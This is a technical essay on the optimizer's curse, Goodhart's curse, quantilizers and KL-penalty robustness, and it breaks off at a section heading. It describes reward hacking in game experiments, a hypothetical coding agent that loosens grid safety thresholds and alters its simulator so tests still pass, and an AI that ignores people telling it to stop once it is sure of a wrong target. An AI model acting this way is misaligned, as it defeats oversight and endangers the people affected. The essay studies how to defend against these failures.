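Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts that the correction may work very well for an organization with long records of its forecasts and their results. Most philanthropic decisions have no such records. In those cases, Smith argues, the correction replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs a well-founded prior, which nobody has.

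Smith's example is the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a brain on a computer, within Smith's lifetime. Smith's first guess is 1 in 10,000, the second is 1 in 100, and the compromise is 1 in 1,000. Whether such vagueness matters depends on the stakes. If d might be worth −10, all three probabilities are far below the threshold of 0.2, so the decision-maker plays d. If d might instead be worth −1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.003, so the decision-maker plays d at 1 in 1,000 but refuses it at 1 in 100.

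The usual reply, which Smith quotes from Nate Soares of MIRI, is that one has to turn uncertainty into a probability in order to act at all. Anyone who plays d does act as if p were below the threshold, but they need not choose d by first settling on a value of p. They could instead treat a range of values as possible and apply minimax regret. If p may be 0.1 or 0.3, always playing c or always playing d risks a regret of 1.5, while an even lottery between them risks only 0.75. So if Smith's objection succeeds, randomizing may again be justified, but only if we give up maximizing expected value under a single prior.

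Christian Smith later clarified that Bayesian methods are technically correct, and that the dispute is about how many real problems allow the precision these methods need. Smith offers no replacement formula, but recommends consulting several models and favouring projects whose results can be measured soon. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse. However, GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. This discount is based on judgement and serves much the same purpose as a shrinkage factor.

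### When a higher score is a worse sign

With known normal noise, the corrected score always rises with the raw score. This can fail when the noise level is unknown, because an extreme score is then evidence that the score is unreliable. Suppose that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise standard deviation is 0.5 for nine options in ten and 5 for the tenth, but we can't tell which options are noisy. A score of 2 is corrected to 1.45, and a score of 2.5 to 1.60. But a score of 4 probably comes from a noisy option, so it is corrected to only 0.41, and a score of 5 to 0.20. Beyond that, the corrected value rises by about 0.04 per point.

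*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) summarizes a model of this kind that Denrell and Liu developed in 2012. In the model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself, for instance through word of mouth. If reinforcement varies more than merit does, the top performers are mainly those whose luck was reinforced most, and the second-best performers have the highest expected merit. The paper also cites data on 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted results for their next single. These data fit the model but do not show that its mechanism is the cause, since hits differ from lesser successes in more than luck.

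In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that selection can fail when errors are both heavy-tailed and persistent. They simulated 50 firms, half of them highly skilled on average, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. When each firm's noise stayed fixed for its lifetime, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising if the noise was normal, but rose and then fell back towards one half if it was heavy-tailed. When the noise was redrawn every period, selection worked even with heavy tails, because surviving many independent tests is good evidence of skill. Rescoring the same answer with a fixed reward model provides no such independent test.

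These results count against the simple shrinkage formula, not Bayesian correction in general. A decision-maker who knew about the two noise levels would choose an option with a score of 2.5 over one with a score of 5. This is the closest that maximizing expected value comes to soft optimization, since the chosen option is well below the highest proxy score. But the decision-maker still selects one option with certainty, and relies on a detailed model of the errors to determine where to stop.

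### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky combined it with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose people try to convey their true values V to a powerful AI system, which ends up with a proxy U. Even if U is as likely to be too high as too low for any given action, a search for the highest U will tend to find actions where U overstates V. A more capable system searches more actions, so it finds larger overstatements.

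Yudkowsky's main concern is that the Bayesian correction is vulnerable to the same problem. The corrected score is itself a proxy, and a wide search will find the places where the prior or the noise estimates are wrong. The option above with a score of 3 has a noise standard deviation of 2. If the decision-maker mistakes that standard deviation for 0.5, the option's corrected score is 2.4 instead of 0.6, and it beats the better option, which has a corrected score of 1.2. Among many options, those whose noise the decision-maker has underestimated are especially likely to win.

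An AI system's uncertainty about human values may also fail to protect people for long. In Yudkowsky's example, designers define the system's target in terms of human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is cautious and treats human objections as evidence about its target. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that the definition implies giving people heroin. The target still differs from true value, but because the system is no longer uncertain about the target, it learns nothing from people who tell it to stop.

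This can happen, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, for example, maximizing U is still the best way to obtain a high V. Yudkowsky describes mild optimization as a possible way to address the problem directly, but warns that a strong optimizer may find any loophole in the definition of mildness.

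## Quantilizers and the bound on unknown costs

Bayesian correction requires a probability distribution over the proxy's errors. Jessica Taylor's argument for quantilizers requires much less, namely a limit on the average error under the base distribution π0. It has three premises:

- **The proxy omits a cost.** Every action x has V(x) = U(x) − c(x), where c(x) is zero or more. The proxy may overstate an action's value but never understates it.
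- **The base distribution incurs little of that cost.** The decision-maker knows nothing about c except that its average under π0, Σ π0(x)c(x), is at most some small number k.
- **The decision-maker limits the worst case.** It wants the highest expected proxy score it can get under a limit on how large the expected cost could be.

MIRI gives the example of a system that trades stocks to make money without regard for whether it causes a crash. Human traders rarely cause crashes, so trades drawn from human behaviour have a low average cost even if nobody has specified that cost.

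### The theorem

Since a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as π0 does, and costs are never negative,

Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (π0(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q) Σ π0(x)c(x) ≤ k/q.

For any cost function, sampling from the top tenth of π0 therefore costs at most 10 times as much as following π0, and sampling from the top hundredth costs at most 100 times as much.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best policy with this property. Suppose the decision-maker requires that, for every possible cost function, the expected cost of a policy π be at most 1/q times that of π0. One possible cost function assigns cost 1 to a single action x and 0 to every other action, so π(x) can be at most π0(x)/q. The same cap applies to every action, and by the inequality above, any policy that stays within these caps meets the requirement.

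A quantilizer maximizes the expected proxy score under the caps. It gives the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. Any policy with a lower expected score puts probability on some action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so moving probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected score.

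The same policies are optimal under maximin. Imagine an opponent who can place costs on any actions, provided that π0's average cost stays within k. The opponent does most damage by loading everything onto the action whose probability has grown most relative to π0. If that action is r times as likely as before, the expected cost is k·r, and the policy's guaranteed true value is

expected proxy − k·r.

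For any given r, the quantilizer with q = 1/r has the highest expected proxy reward. Some quantilizer therefore always has the best guarantee, although it may be the one with q = 1, which just imitates π0.

### The four actions again

Suppose that action d has a proxy score of 5 but a true value of −10, and that the scores of a, b and c are exact. The cost of d is then 15. Since π0 plays d one time in a hundred, the base cost is 0.15. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 plays d one time in ten, so its expected cost is 1.5, which exactly meets the bound.

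| Policy | Probability of d | Expected proxy | Expected cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.15 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 3.00 | −0.40 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 0.353 | 2.63 | 5.30 | −2.67 |
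| Maximizer | 1 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The Gibbs policy does badly because it makes d 35 times as likely, which raises the cost by the same factor. A larger β would reduce the damage.

Always playing c would be worth 2, more than any policy in the table, but the decision-maker does not know that d carries the cost. If c carried all of it, the cost of c would be 0.15/0.19, or 0.79, and always playing c would be worth only 1.21. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 is worth at least 1.40 whichever actions carry the cost. A comment on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* explains the intuition: a worst-case value function can spike downwards at any one action, and randomizing over several actions smooths out the spike. The assumed bound on the proxy's error therefore justifies a lottery, at least for someone who accepts maximin.

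It also determines q if the decision-maker knows k. The decision-maker should add actions in descending order of proxy score as long as the next action's score exceeds the value guaranteed so far. With k = 0.15, playing d alone guarantees only −10. Action c scores 2, so adding it raises the guarantee, to 1.40. Action b scores only 1, so it should stay out, and the best q is 0.2. If k were below 0.03, the best policy would be to play d every time. The best q would be 0.5 for k between 0.23 and 0.73, and 1 for k above 0.73. A decision-maker who cannot estimate k still has the 1/q bound but cannot tell which q to use.

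In the table, q = 0.5 is too large, because the mediocre action b takes up 60 per cent of the policy. At q = 0.05, which is too small, the policy plays d too often and does worse than π0. Sometimes no q helps, because the proxy itself is at fault. If c were also worth −10, π0 would be worth −1.7 and every q below 1 would do worse, because the only actions with high proxy scores would be harmful.

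One alternative is to sample from all actions whose scores come within, say, 10 per cent of the maximum. This excludes mediocre actions, but here it would select only d. It is better suited to a goal that many safe actions can fully achieve, such as making one paperclip, with no credit for making more.

### When the proxy can also understate value

Carey drops the premise that the proxy never understates value. The proxy can now omit gains as well as costs, but k still limits the average amount by which it overstates value under π0. The policy with the best guarantee then depends on which omissions are possible.

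| Possible omissions | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Costs of any size, gains up to m | A quantilizer |
| Costs up to L, gains of any size | Either the maximizer or imitation of π0 |
| Costs and gains of any size | Imitation of π0 |

In the first case, the quantilizer's expected cost can reach k/q + m(1 − q)/q. The extra term appears because hidden gains on actions the quantilizer avoids can offset large costs on actions it favours in the average under π0. With k = 0.15, q = 0.1 and m = 1, the top tenth of π0 could have an average cost of 10.5. If the other nine-tenths had a hidden gain of 1, the average cost under π0 would still be only 0.15. Allowing for hidden gains has the same effect on the best q as raising k by m. In the running example, any m above 0.58 takes k + m past 0.73, so imitation becomes the best choice.

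In the second case, an intermediate quantilizer is never the best choice. Any policy other than π0 plays some action relatively less often than π0 does. A large enough hidden gain on that action lets every other action carry the full cost L without breaking the limit on π0. The policy is then worth no more than a weighted average of what imitation guarantees (the base distribution's expected proxy minus k) and what maximizing guarantees (the maximum proxy minus L), so the option with the higher guarantee is at least as good. In the running example, the better option changes from maximizing to imitation when L rises above 4.42.

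If hidden gains and hidden costs are both unlimited, every departure from π0 can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if π0 plays action a half the time and action d one time in a hundred, a hidden gain of g from a and a hidden cost of 50g from d cancel in expectation. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 never plays a and plays d one time in ten, so it loses 5g on average, and g can be arbitrarily large.

This case may be realistic, because ordinary human actions can have large, unforeseeable good and bad effects that roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer might preserve the bad effects without the good ones. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper identifies a related weakness, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

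Carey tested quantilizers on three games, Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball, by training neural networks to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which omitted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. In all three games, reinforcement learning on the proxy scored well on the proxy but poorly on true performance, where the quantilizers did better.

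Imitating all the demonstrations was a harder baseline to beat. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of these was Video Pinball, the only game where the omitted term was always a cost and Taylor's guarantee therefore applied. The experiments thus support quantilizing over maximizing, but give little support to the theory of when quantilizing should beat imitation. The networks also only approximated true quantilizers, and the top hundredth of Carey's 380 Video Pinball demonstrations was about four games.

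### Is the base distribution safe?

The bound is a multiple of the base cost, so it offers less reassurance when the base cost is high. Suppose π0 played d with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then play d every time. The base cost would be 1.5 and the bound 15, so the theorem would still hold but would offer no protection. A quantilizer avoids a high-scoring disaster only if the disaster's probability under π0 is far below q. If that probability is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may raise it to one in a thousand.

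One reason to expect a low base cost is that causing a catastrophe takes skill. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that acts at random with one that competently pursues a random goal. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A coding agent that makes random changes to an electricity grid's software will struggle to get one accepted. A capable agent whose proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

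Marklund and colleagues assume a large gap in true value between these two kinds of agent. They then prove that a small amount of optimization can beat the best random behaviour, even if the proxy carries very little information about true value. Their proof uses a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer. It shows that some suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, but it doesn't show that a given proxy will work.

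Random behaviour is safe but makes a poor base for a quantilizer because it rarely achieves anything. If one random plan in a billion is useful, q has to be around one in a billion, and the bound on cost becomes a billion times the base cost. A base distribution of human actions allows a much larger q, because competent actions are common in it. But people can also do harm competently, so the case for a low base cost has to rest on their record of avoiding the harm in question, rather than on incompetence.

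In practice, the base is usually a model trained to imitate people, which may give some probability to things people would never do. If people never play d but the model plays it one time in a hundred, the human base cost is zero and the model's is 0.15. The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the model's cost. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for KL limits. Training an imitator keeps the divergence of the humans from the model small, but this doesn't limit the divergence of a third policy from the humans, even if that policy stays close to the model.

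Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. One can alter the best hypothesis so far to say that people will behave as usual until some new kind of event, and then pursue maximum reward. If the event is simple to describe, the altered program is only slightly longer. It fits the past data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the alteration takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give the altered hypothesis about a millionth as much weight as the original. Once the event occurs, a quantilizer with q of about one in a million could pursue only reward.

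More training data barely helps, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also trained an agent with a KL penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent exploited the fact that the model rarely rules out simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version requires too much computation to run, and they could not test the proposal.

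### Many decisions in a row

Quantilizing each step of a long task separately can destroy the guarantee. Suppose a system types ten digits into a keypad, π0 picks each digit at random, and one ten-digit code causes a disaster. With q = 0.1 at each step, every digit is at most ten times as likely as under π0. But these factors of ten multiply across steps. If the proxy happens to score the code's digit highest at each step, the system types the code with certainty, while π0 would type it one time in ten billion. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

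Quantilizing the whole sequence at once restores the bound, so the code comes up at most once in a billion attempts, but it also weakens the search. Spreading a total factor of ten evenly over ten steps gives each step a q of about 0.79, which is close to imitation. Quantilizing each step separately is acceptable if the steps are independent and the total cost is the sum of the steps' costs, because the 1/q bound then applies to each of those costs. The keypad example's cost is not such a sum, because no single digit has a cost of its own.

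LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists work from 2018 in which Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to finite Markov decision processes. In these problems, an agent moves among a finite set of states, and each action affects which state comes next. The proxy is a reward for each state, and the unknown cost is a penalty for each state. A "quantilal" policy has the highest guaranteed value of

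average reward − k · max over s of (time in s under π / time in s under π0),

where k limits the average penalty under π0 and later time may count for less. This is the same trade-off as before, with the time spent in each state in place of the probability of each action. The solution no longer has the simple form of sampling from a top fraction, because the agent cannot divide its time among states in any way it likes. It is still practical to compute. When the discount rate is constant, there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state, and linear programming can find one in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize.

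The guarantee covers harm from a combination of steps only if the state records the combination. If the state includes all the digits typed so far, the state in which the code is complete can carry the penalty, and the formula discourages the agent from reaching it much more often than π0 does. If the state records only the latest digit, no state identifies the completed code, so the guarantee does not cover the harm from entering it.

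*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) justifies a similar rule without assuming a low base cost. An agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each of N states, but the observation is wrong in up to m of them. The agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. If observed rewards are spread evenly, at least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which keeps the average regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². With one corrupt state in 100, the threshold is 0.9 and the regret is at most 0.19. A maximizer might settle in the corrupt state and have a regret of 1.

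### Is a quantilizer just a limited maximizer?

LessWrong also lists a 2021 argument that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. Suppose a maximizer can choose only strategies that can be described in at most n bits, and π0 favours short strategies, giving an n-bit strategy a probability of about 2^−n. The maximizer's choice and all strategies with higher proxy scores then make up at least that share of π0, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n scores at least as well on the proxy.

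Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can list strategies as if it were drawing them from π0. If the list is a few times 2^n strategies long, at least one of them almost certainly belongs to the top 2^−n. Its position on the list takes about n bits to write down, so a maximizer with slightly more than n bits can select it. The two agents are therefore equally good at raising the proxy, up to a constant number of bits. According to the objection, quantilizers are no improvement, since AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's output and found it unsatisfactory.

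However, this equivalence in proxy scores does not extend to the costs that Taylor's theorem bounds. A maximizer that searches a fixed list always picks the same strategy, and that strategy may carry the whole cost. Best-of-N sampling does limit expected cost, because it takes fresh random draws from π0. An agent can play x only if x is among its N draws, which has a probability of at most N·π0(x). Its expected cost is therefore at most N times the base cost, just as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the running example, the best of ten draws is worth 0.74, close to the quantilizer's 0.80. A quantilizer thus resembles an optimizer that can choose only among random draws from π0, and its guarantee comes from that restriction.

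The choice of π0 also affects how much the objection matters. Under a distribution that favours short descriptions, "build a maximizer and let it decide" may be a fairly probable strategy, and a quantilizer with a small enough q could select it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing decisions to a maximizer if doing so is rare under π0. That is plausible when π0 describes human actions and q is 0.25, which is about as much selection as taking the best of four human attempts. If a task requires 100 bits of selection, the bound on cost is 2^100 times the base cost, and the quantilizer's guarantee is no more useful than the limited maximizer's.

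## The KL penalty as a hedge against an adversarial reward

Taylor justifies quantilizers by supposing that an opponent assigns hidden costs to actions. A similar argument justifies the KL penalty, but with a different constraint on the opponent. The proof uses the same identity as the derivation of the Gibbs policy.

### From penalty to adversary

Let C(x) = U(x) − V(x) be the proxy error. Imagine that an adversary chooses it, lowering the reward for action x when C(x) is positive and raising it when C(x) is negative. The earlier identity holds for any function of the actions, so we can put C in place of U:

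Σ π(x)C(x) − β KL(π‖π0) = β log A − β KL(π‖π_C).

Here A = Σ π0(x) exp(C(x)/β), the average of exp(C/β) under the base distribution, and π_C is the policy proportional to π0 exp(C/β). The last term is never positive, so

Σ π(x)C(x) ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β log A.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the proxy overstates the policy's value. Subtracting it from the expected proxy gives a bound for every policy and every error:

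true value ≥ expected proxy − β KL(π‖π0) − β log A.

If A is at most 1, the log term cannot hurt, and the policy's true value is at least its penalized score. The adversary can also reach this bound by choosing C(x) = β log(π(x)/π0(x)), which makes A exactly 1. It follows that

expected proxy − β KL(π‖π0) = min over C with A ≤ 1 of Σ π(x)(U(x) − C(x)).

This is an instance of convex duality, which expresses a curved function (here the penalty) as the maximum of a family of linear functions. The Gibbs policy maximizes the left-hand side, so it is also the maximin policy when the uncertainty set contains exactly the errors with A ≤ 1.

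Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, present the result as a game. They started from a theory in which the KL penalty represents the resources used to process information. In their game, the agent chooses a policy, and then an imaginary adversary subtracts an amount from each payoff but incurs a loss that grows exponentially with that amount. This loss restrains the adversary, serving the same purpose as the limit on A.

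### Why every action ends up equally good

With β = 1 in the running example, the adversary's best reply to the Gibbs policy is to change each reward by log Z − U(x), where log Z = 1.436.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Adversary's change | +1.44 | +0.44 | −0.56 | −3.56 |
| Altered reward | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary's best strategy equalizes the rewards in this way. If one action were still better than the others, the agent would play it more, and the adversary would gain by lowering its reward further. The agent is therefore indifferent among its actions, which is also characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

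The agent still has a reason to play the Gibbs policy, because the adversary's reply depends on the policy. If the agent always played d, the adversary could lower d's reward by almost 4.61 and leave the agent with 0.39. Each penalized score calculated earlier is therefore that policy's worst-case true value over this set, and the Gibbs policy has the highest, at 1.44.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the duality to tasks with many steps and to any concave objective, and proves that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because every policy in the table is optimal for the worst-case reward, including the one that always plays a. Much the same happens in longer tasks with a KL penalty, where the adversary adjusts rewards until all actions in a given state have the same value, counting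 future rewards.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

The condition A ≤ 1 limits how far the adversary can lower any one reward. Each term π0(x) exp(C(x)/β) can be at most 1, so C(x) is at most β log(1/π0(x)). With β = 1, this limit is 0.69 for a, 4.61 for d, and only 13.8 for an action that π0 plays one time in a million. Taylor's opponent can lower the rewards of rare actions much further. With an average reduction of 0.15 under π0, it could lower the reward of d by 15 and that of the one-in-a-million action by 150,000.

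For errors outside the set, the log term weakens the bound. Suppose d is really worth 3 and the other scores are exact. Then A = 0.99 + 0.01·exp(2) = 1.064, and the guarantee for the Gibbs policy falls only from 1.44 to 1.37. If d is instead worth −10, A is about 32,700 and the guarantee falls to −8.96. The policy's true value is −2.67, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

The covered set excludes errors that only lower rewards. If C(x) is never negative and is positive for some action that π0 plays, then exp(C/β) is at least 1 everywhere and above 1 for that action, so its average under π0 exceeds 1. The adversary can therefore lower some rewards only by raising others. For any error in the set, the average of C under π0 cannot be positive, so using this set means assuming that the proxy does not overstate the value of π0. Taylor's hidden costs violate this assumption because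 they only lower true value.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a grid world in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent stands next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The hedge therefore makes sense only if the true reward for stepping in the water might be higher than −1.

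Raising the limit on A from 1 to some larger number B allows for downward errors. This lowers every policy's guarantee by β log B, so the Gibbs policy remains the best choice. But the enlarged set still includes errors that raise some rewards. If the decision-maker is sure that true value never exceeds the proxy, these errors are ruled out and the best policy changes. With β = 1 and B = 1.2, the maximin policy plays c with probability 0.49 and d with probability 0.51, and it guarantees 1.98. The adversary lowers c by 0.02 and d by 3.02, and has no reason to change a or b. The Gibbs policy guarantees only 1.55 because it puts nearly a third of its probability on a and b, mediocre actions that are worth playing only if they may be better than their scores suggest.

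### Is the policy robust to its own training reward?

Many reinforcement-learning methods add an entropy bonus instead of subtracting a KL penalty. Entropy, −Σ π(x) log π(x), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With n actions, it equals log n minus the policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so adding β times the entropy is the same as subtracting β times the KL divergence from a uniform π0 and adding β log n to every policy's score. This constant changes the covered set but not which policy is best.

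Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, derive the adversary's set of possible rewards from the entropy bonus. They require the sum of exp(C/β) over actions to be at most 1, whereas the KL condition limits the average to 1. If the error C is zero for all n actions, the sum is n, so the set excludes the training reward. Each term must also be at most 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards. Eysenbach and Levine accordingly state that policies trained with the bonus are not robust to the reward they were trained on. They also find, to their surprise, that a larger entropy bonus makes the set smaller.

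Brekelmans and colleagues attribute both conclusions to the missing constant. With a KL penalty towards a uniform π0, the set of rewards includes the training reward and grows with β.

In the four-action example, both papers can be right about the same policy because they guarantee different numbers. With a uniform π0 and β = 1, the best policy plays d with probability 0.93 and has an expected proxy score of 4.76, or 5.07 with the entropy bonus. The best action scores only 5 under the training reward, so no policy can reach 5.07 there, and a guarantee of 5.07 can hold only for rewards that the adversary has raised. Subtracting log 4 gives 3.69, a guarantee that does hold for the training reward.

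Covering a larger set of rewards usually means a lower guarantee, so it is not always an advantage. Eysenbach and Levine remark that a policy may have to do nothing in order to be robust to everything.

### The penalty determines the set

Each value of β has its own covered set and its own guarantee.

| β | Probability of d | Largest possible cut to d | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
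| 1 | 0.35 | 4.61 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 9.21 | 0.98 |

The duality gives no reason to prefer one row to another. To choose based on evidence, the decision-maker would have to estimate the average of exp(C/β) under π0, and rare, large errors can dominate that average. If d is worth −10, that one action accounts for nearly all of A = 32,700, but a random sample of 50 actions from π0 would miss d about three times in five. The estimate of A would then be exactly 1.

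The existence of an adversary also doesn't determine the form of the penalty, because Husain and colleagues' theorem applies to any concave objective, not just one with a KL penalty. For example, Ortega and Lee show that the quadratic risk penalty investors use corresponds to an adversary who faces a quadratic penalty. They also point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximizes.

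Eysenbach and Levine's experiment on reward robustness has a related weakness. Standard reinforcement learning and the entropy-regularized method both earned a high expected reward, but only the entropy-regularized method earned a high worst-case reward. Eysenbach and Levine calculated that worst case from their own formula, as the original reward minus log π. The experiment therefore confirms that training achieved what the theorem describes, but it provides no evidence about the errors of real proxies.

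Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, choosing the uncertainty set first and deriving the penalty as the largest reduction in expected reward that the set allows. If the sum of squared errors is at most α², for example, the penalty is α times √(Σ π(x)²), which involves no base distribution. Using the penalty instead of solving the equivalent worst-case problems also cut the time to evaluate a policy on a five-by-five grid from 54.8 seconds to 0.02 seconds.

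Derman and colleagues translate the KL penalty into a set in which the adversary can lower each reward by at most β log(π(x)/π0(x)). This limit changes with the policy, so it cannot represent what the decision-maker knew about the proxy before choosing a policy. If the limits were fixed in advance and independent across actions, the adversary would lower every reward as far as possible, and some single action would be optimal. The condition A ≤ 1 is also fixed in advance, but it makes randomizing worthwhile because lowering one reward leaves less room to lower the others.

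Eysenbach and Levine tested a way to keep the entropy bonus while starting from an explicit set of possible rewards. They drew five random reward functions over five actions and treated each as possibly true. They searched for a new reward whose covered set contained all five, then computed the entropy-regularized policy for it. Over ten such problems, this policy achieved on average 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60 per cent for choosing uniformly at random and 56 per cent for choosing the action with the highest minimum across the five rewards. Because the method changes the reward, it does not justify adding a bonus to the original proxy.

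### Recent uses and corrections

Other regularizers protect against other errors. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a bonus for visiting many states. It links the bonus to robustness against reward errors that are limited in total size but may all fall in one place, as when a goal has moved.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue against the usual uncertainty sets because they contain many rewards that rank policies identically. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, and in longer tasks so does a wider family of changes called potential-based reward shaping. They keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards. In their experiments, this produced higher returns than other robust methods and smaller losses when rewards changed.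 With a KL penalty, however, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's score, so the best penalized policy stays the same. Any gain over the same penalty without shaping must therefore come from easier training.

Removing duplicates can also change the maximin policy, because maximin compares levels of reward across the set. Liu and colleagues illustrate their idea with two actions whose rewards may each lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of 0. If we subtract the second action's reward from both, the only maximin policy always plays the second action. If we subtract the average of the two rewards instead, the only maximin policy plays each action with probability 1/2. Liu and colleagues' theorem that the worst case stays the same relies on a convention that shaping adds nothing to any policy's return, which rules out such shifts. A seemingly harmless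 constant matters here for the same reason as in the dispute over the entropy bonus.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far the policy can move, but the agent still optimizes a faulty proxy, and the paper recommends improving the proxy instead. It also notes that some developers now train large language models without a KL penalty. One of the two examples it gives used rule-based rewards, which may leave less error to hedge against.

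### An adversary who changes beliefs

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use the same mathematics for a different kind of doubt. Their decision-maker has a probability distribution p over states of the world but does not fully trust it. An adversary may replace p with another distribution p′, at a price of θ times the KL divergence of p′ from p. The decision-maker chooses the policy with the highest value of

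min over p′ of [expected value under p′ + θ KL(p′‖p)] = −θ log(average under p of exp(−value/θ)).

Economists call these multiplier preferences, and Tomasz Strzalecki gave axioms for them in 2011. He started from a broader family, variational preferences, in which the adversary's penalty can be any suitable convex function of p′. Under mild further conditions, adding Savage's sure-thing principle leaves only the KL penalty. Under this principle, a choice between two options should not depend on states in which both have the same outcome.

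These axioms do not support a KL penalty on policies. The adversary changes the probabilities of states but not the reward in each state. The divergence measures a distance between beliefs, and the setup includes no base distribution over actions.

A decision-maker with multiplier preferences can still prefer a lottery. Suppose, as earlier, that only d's score is in doubt and d is worth −10 with probability 0.1, so that always playing d maximises expected value. If θ = 5 and the adversary must choose p′ before the lottery is drawn, the best policy plays c with probability 0.73 and d with probability 0.27. The adversary's best reply raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives c and d the same expected value. The indifference property therefore holds here too, but only between c and d. The policy never plays a or b, whereas a KL penalty towards π0 would always give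 them some probability. When θ is above about 18.5, the decision-maker trusts p enough to play d every time.

One system can include both kinds of doubt. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies a Hansen-Sargent-style adversary to a reward model's uncertainty about each response, and notes that the adversary's coefficient need not equal the one on the policy's KL penalty.

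## How the shape of proxy error decides which penalty works

The KL penalty's guarantee depends on the average of exp(C/β) under the base distribution π0, where C = U − V is the proxy error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than exp(−st) for every positive s, this average is infinite for every β and the guarantee is vacuous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then have an enormous expected proxy score and almost no KL divergence from π0, yet are no better than π0. A penalty for moving away from π0 therefore helps only if its measure of distance suits the distribution of the error.

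### A large proxy gain for almost no KL divergence

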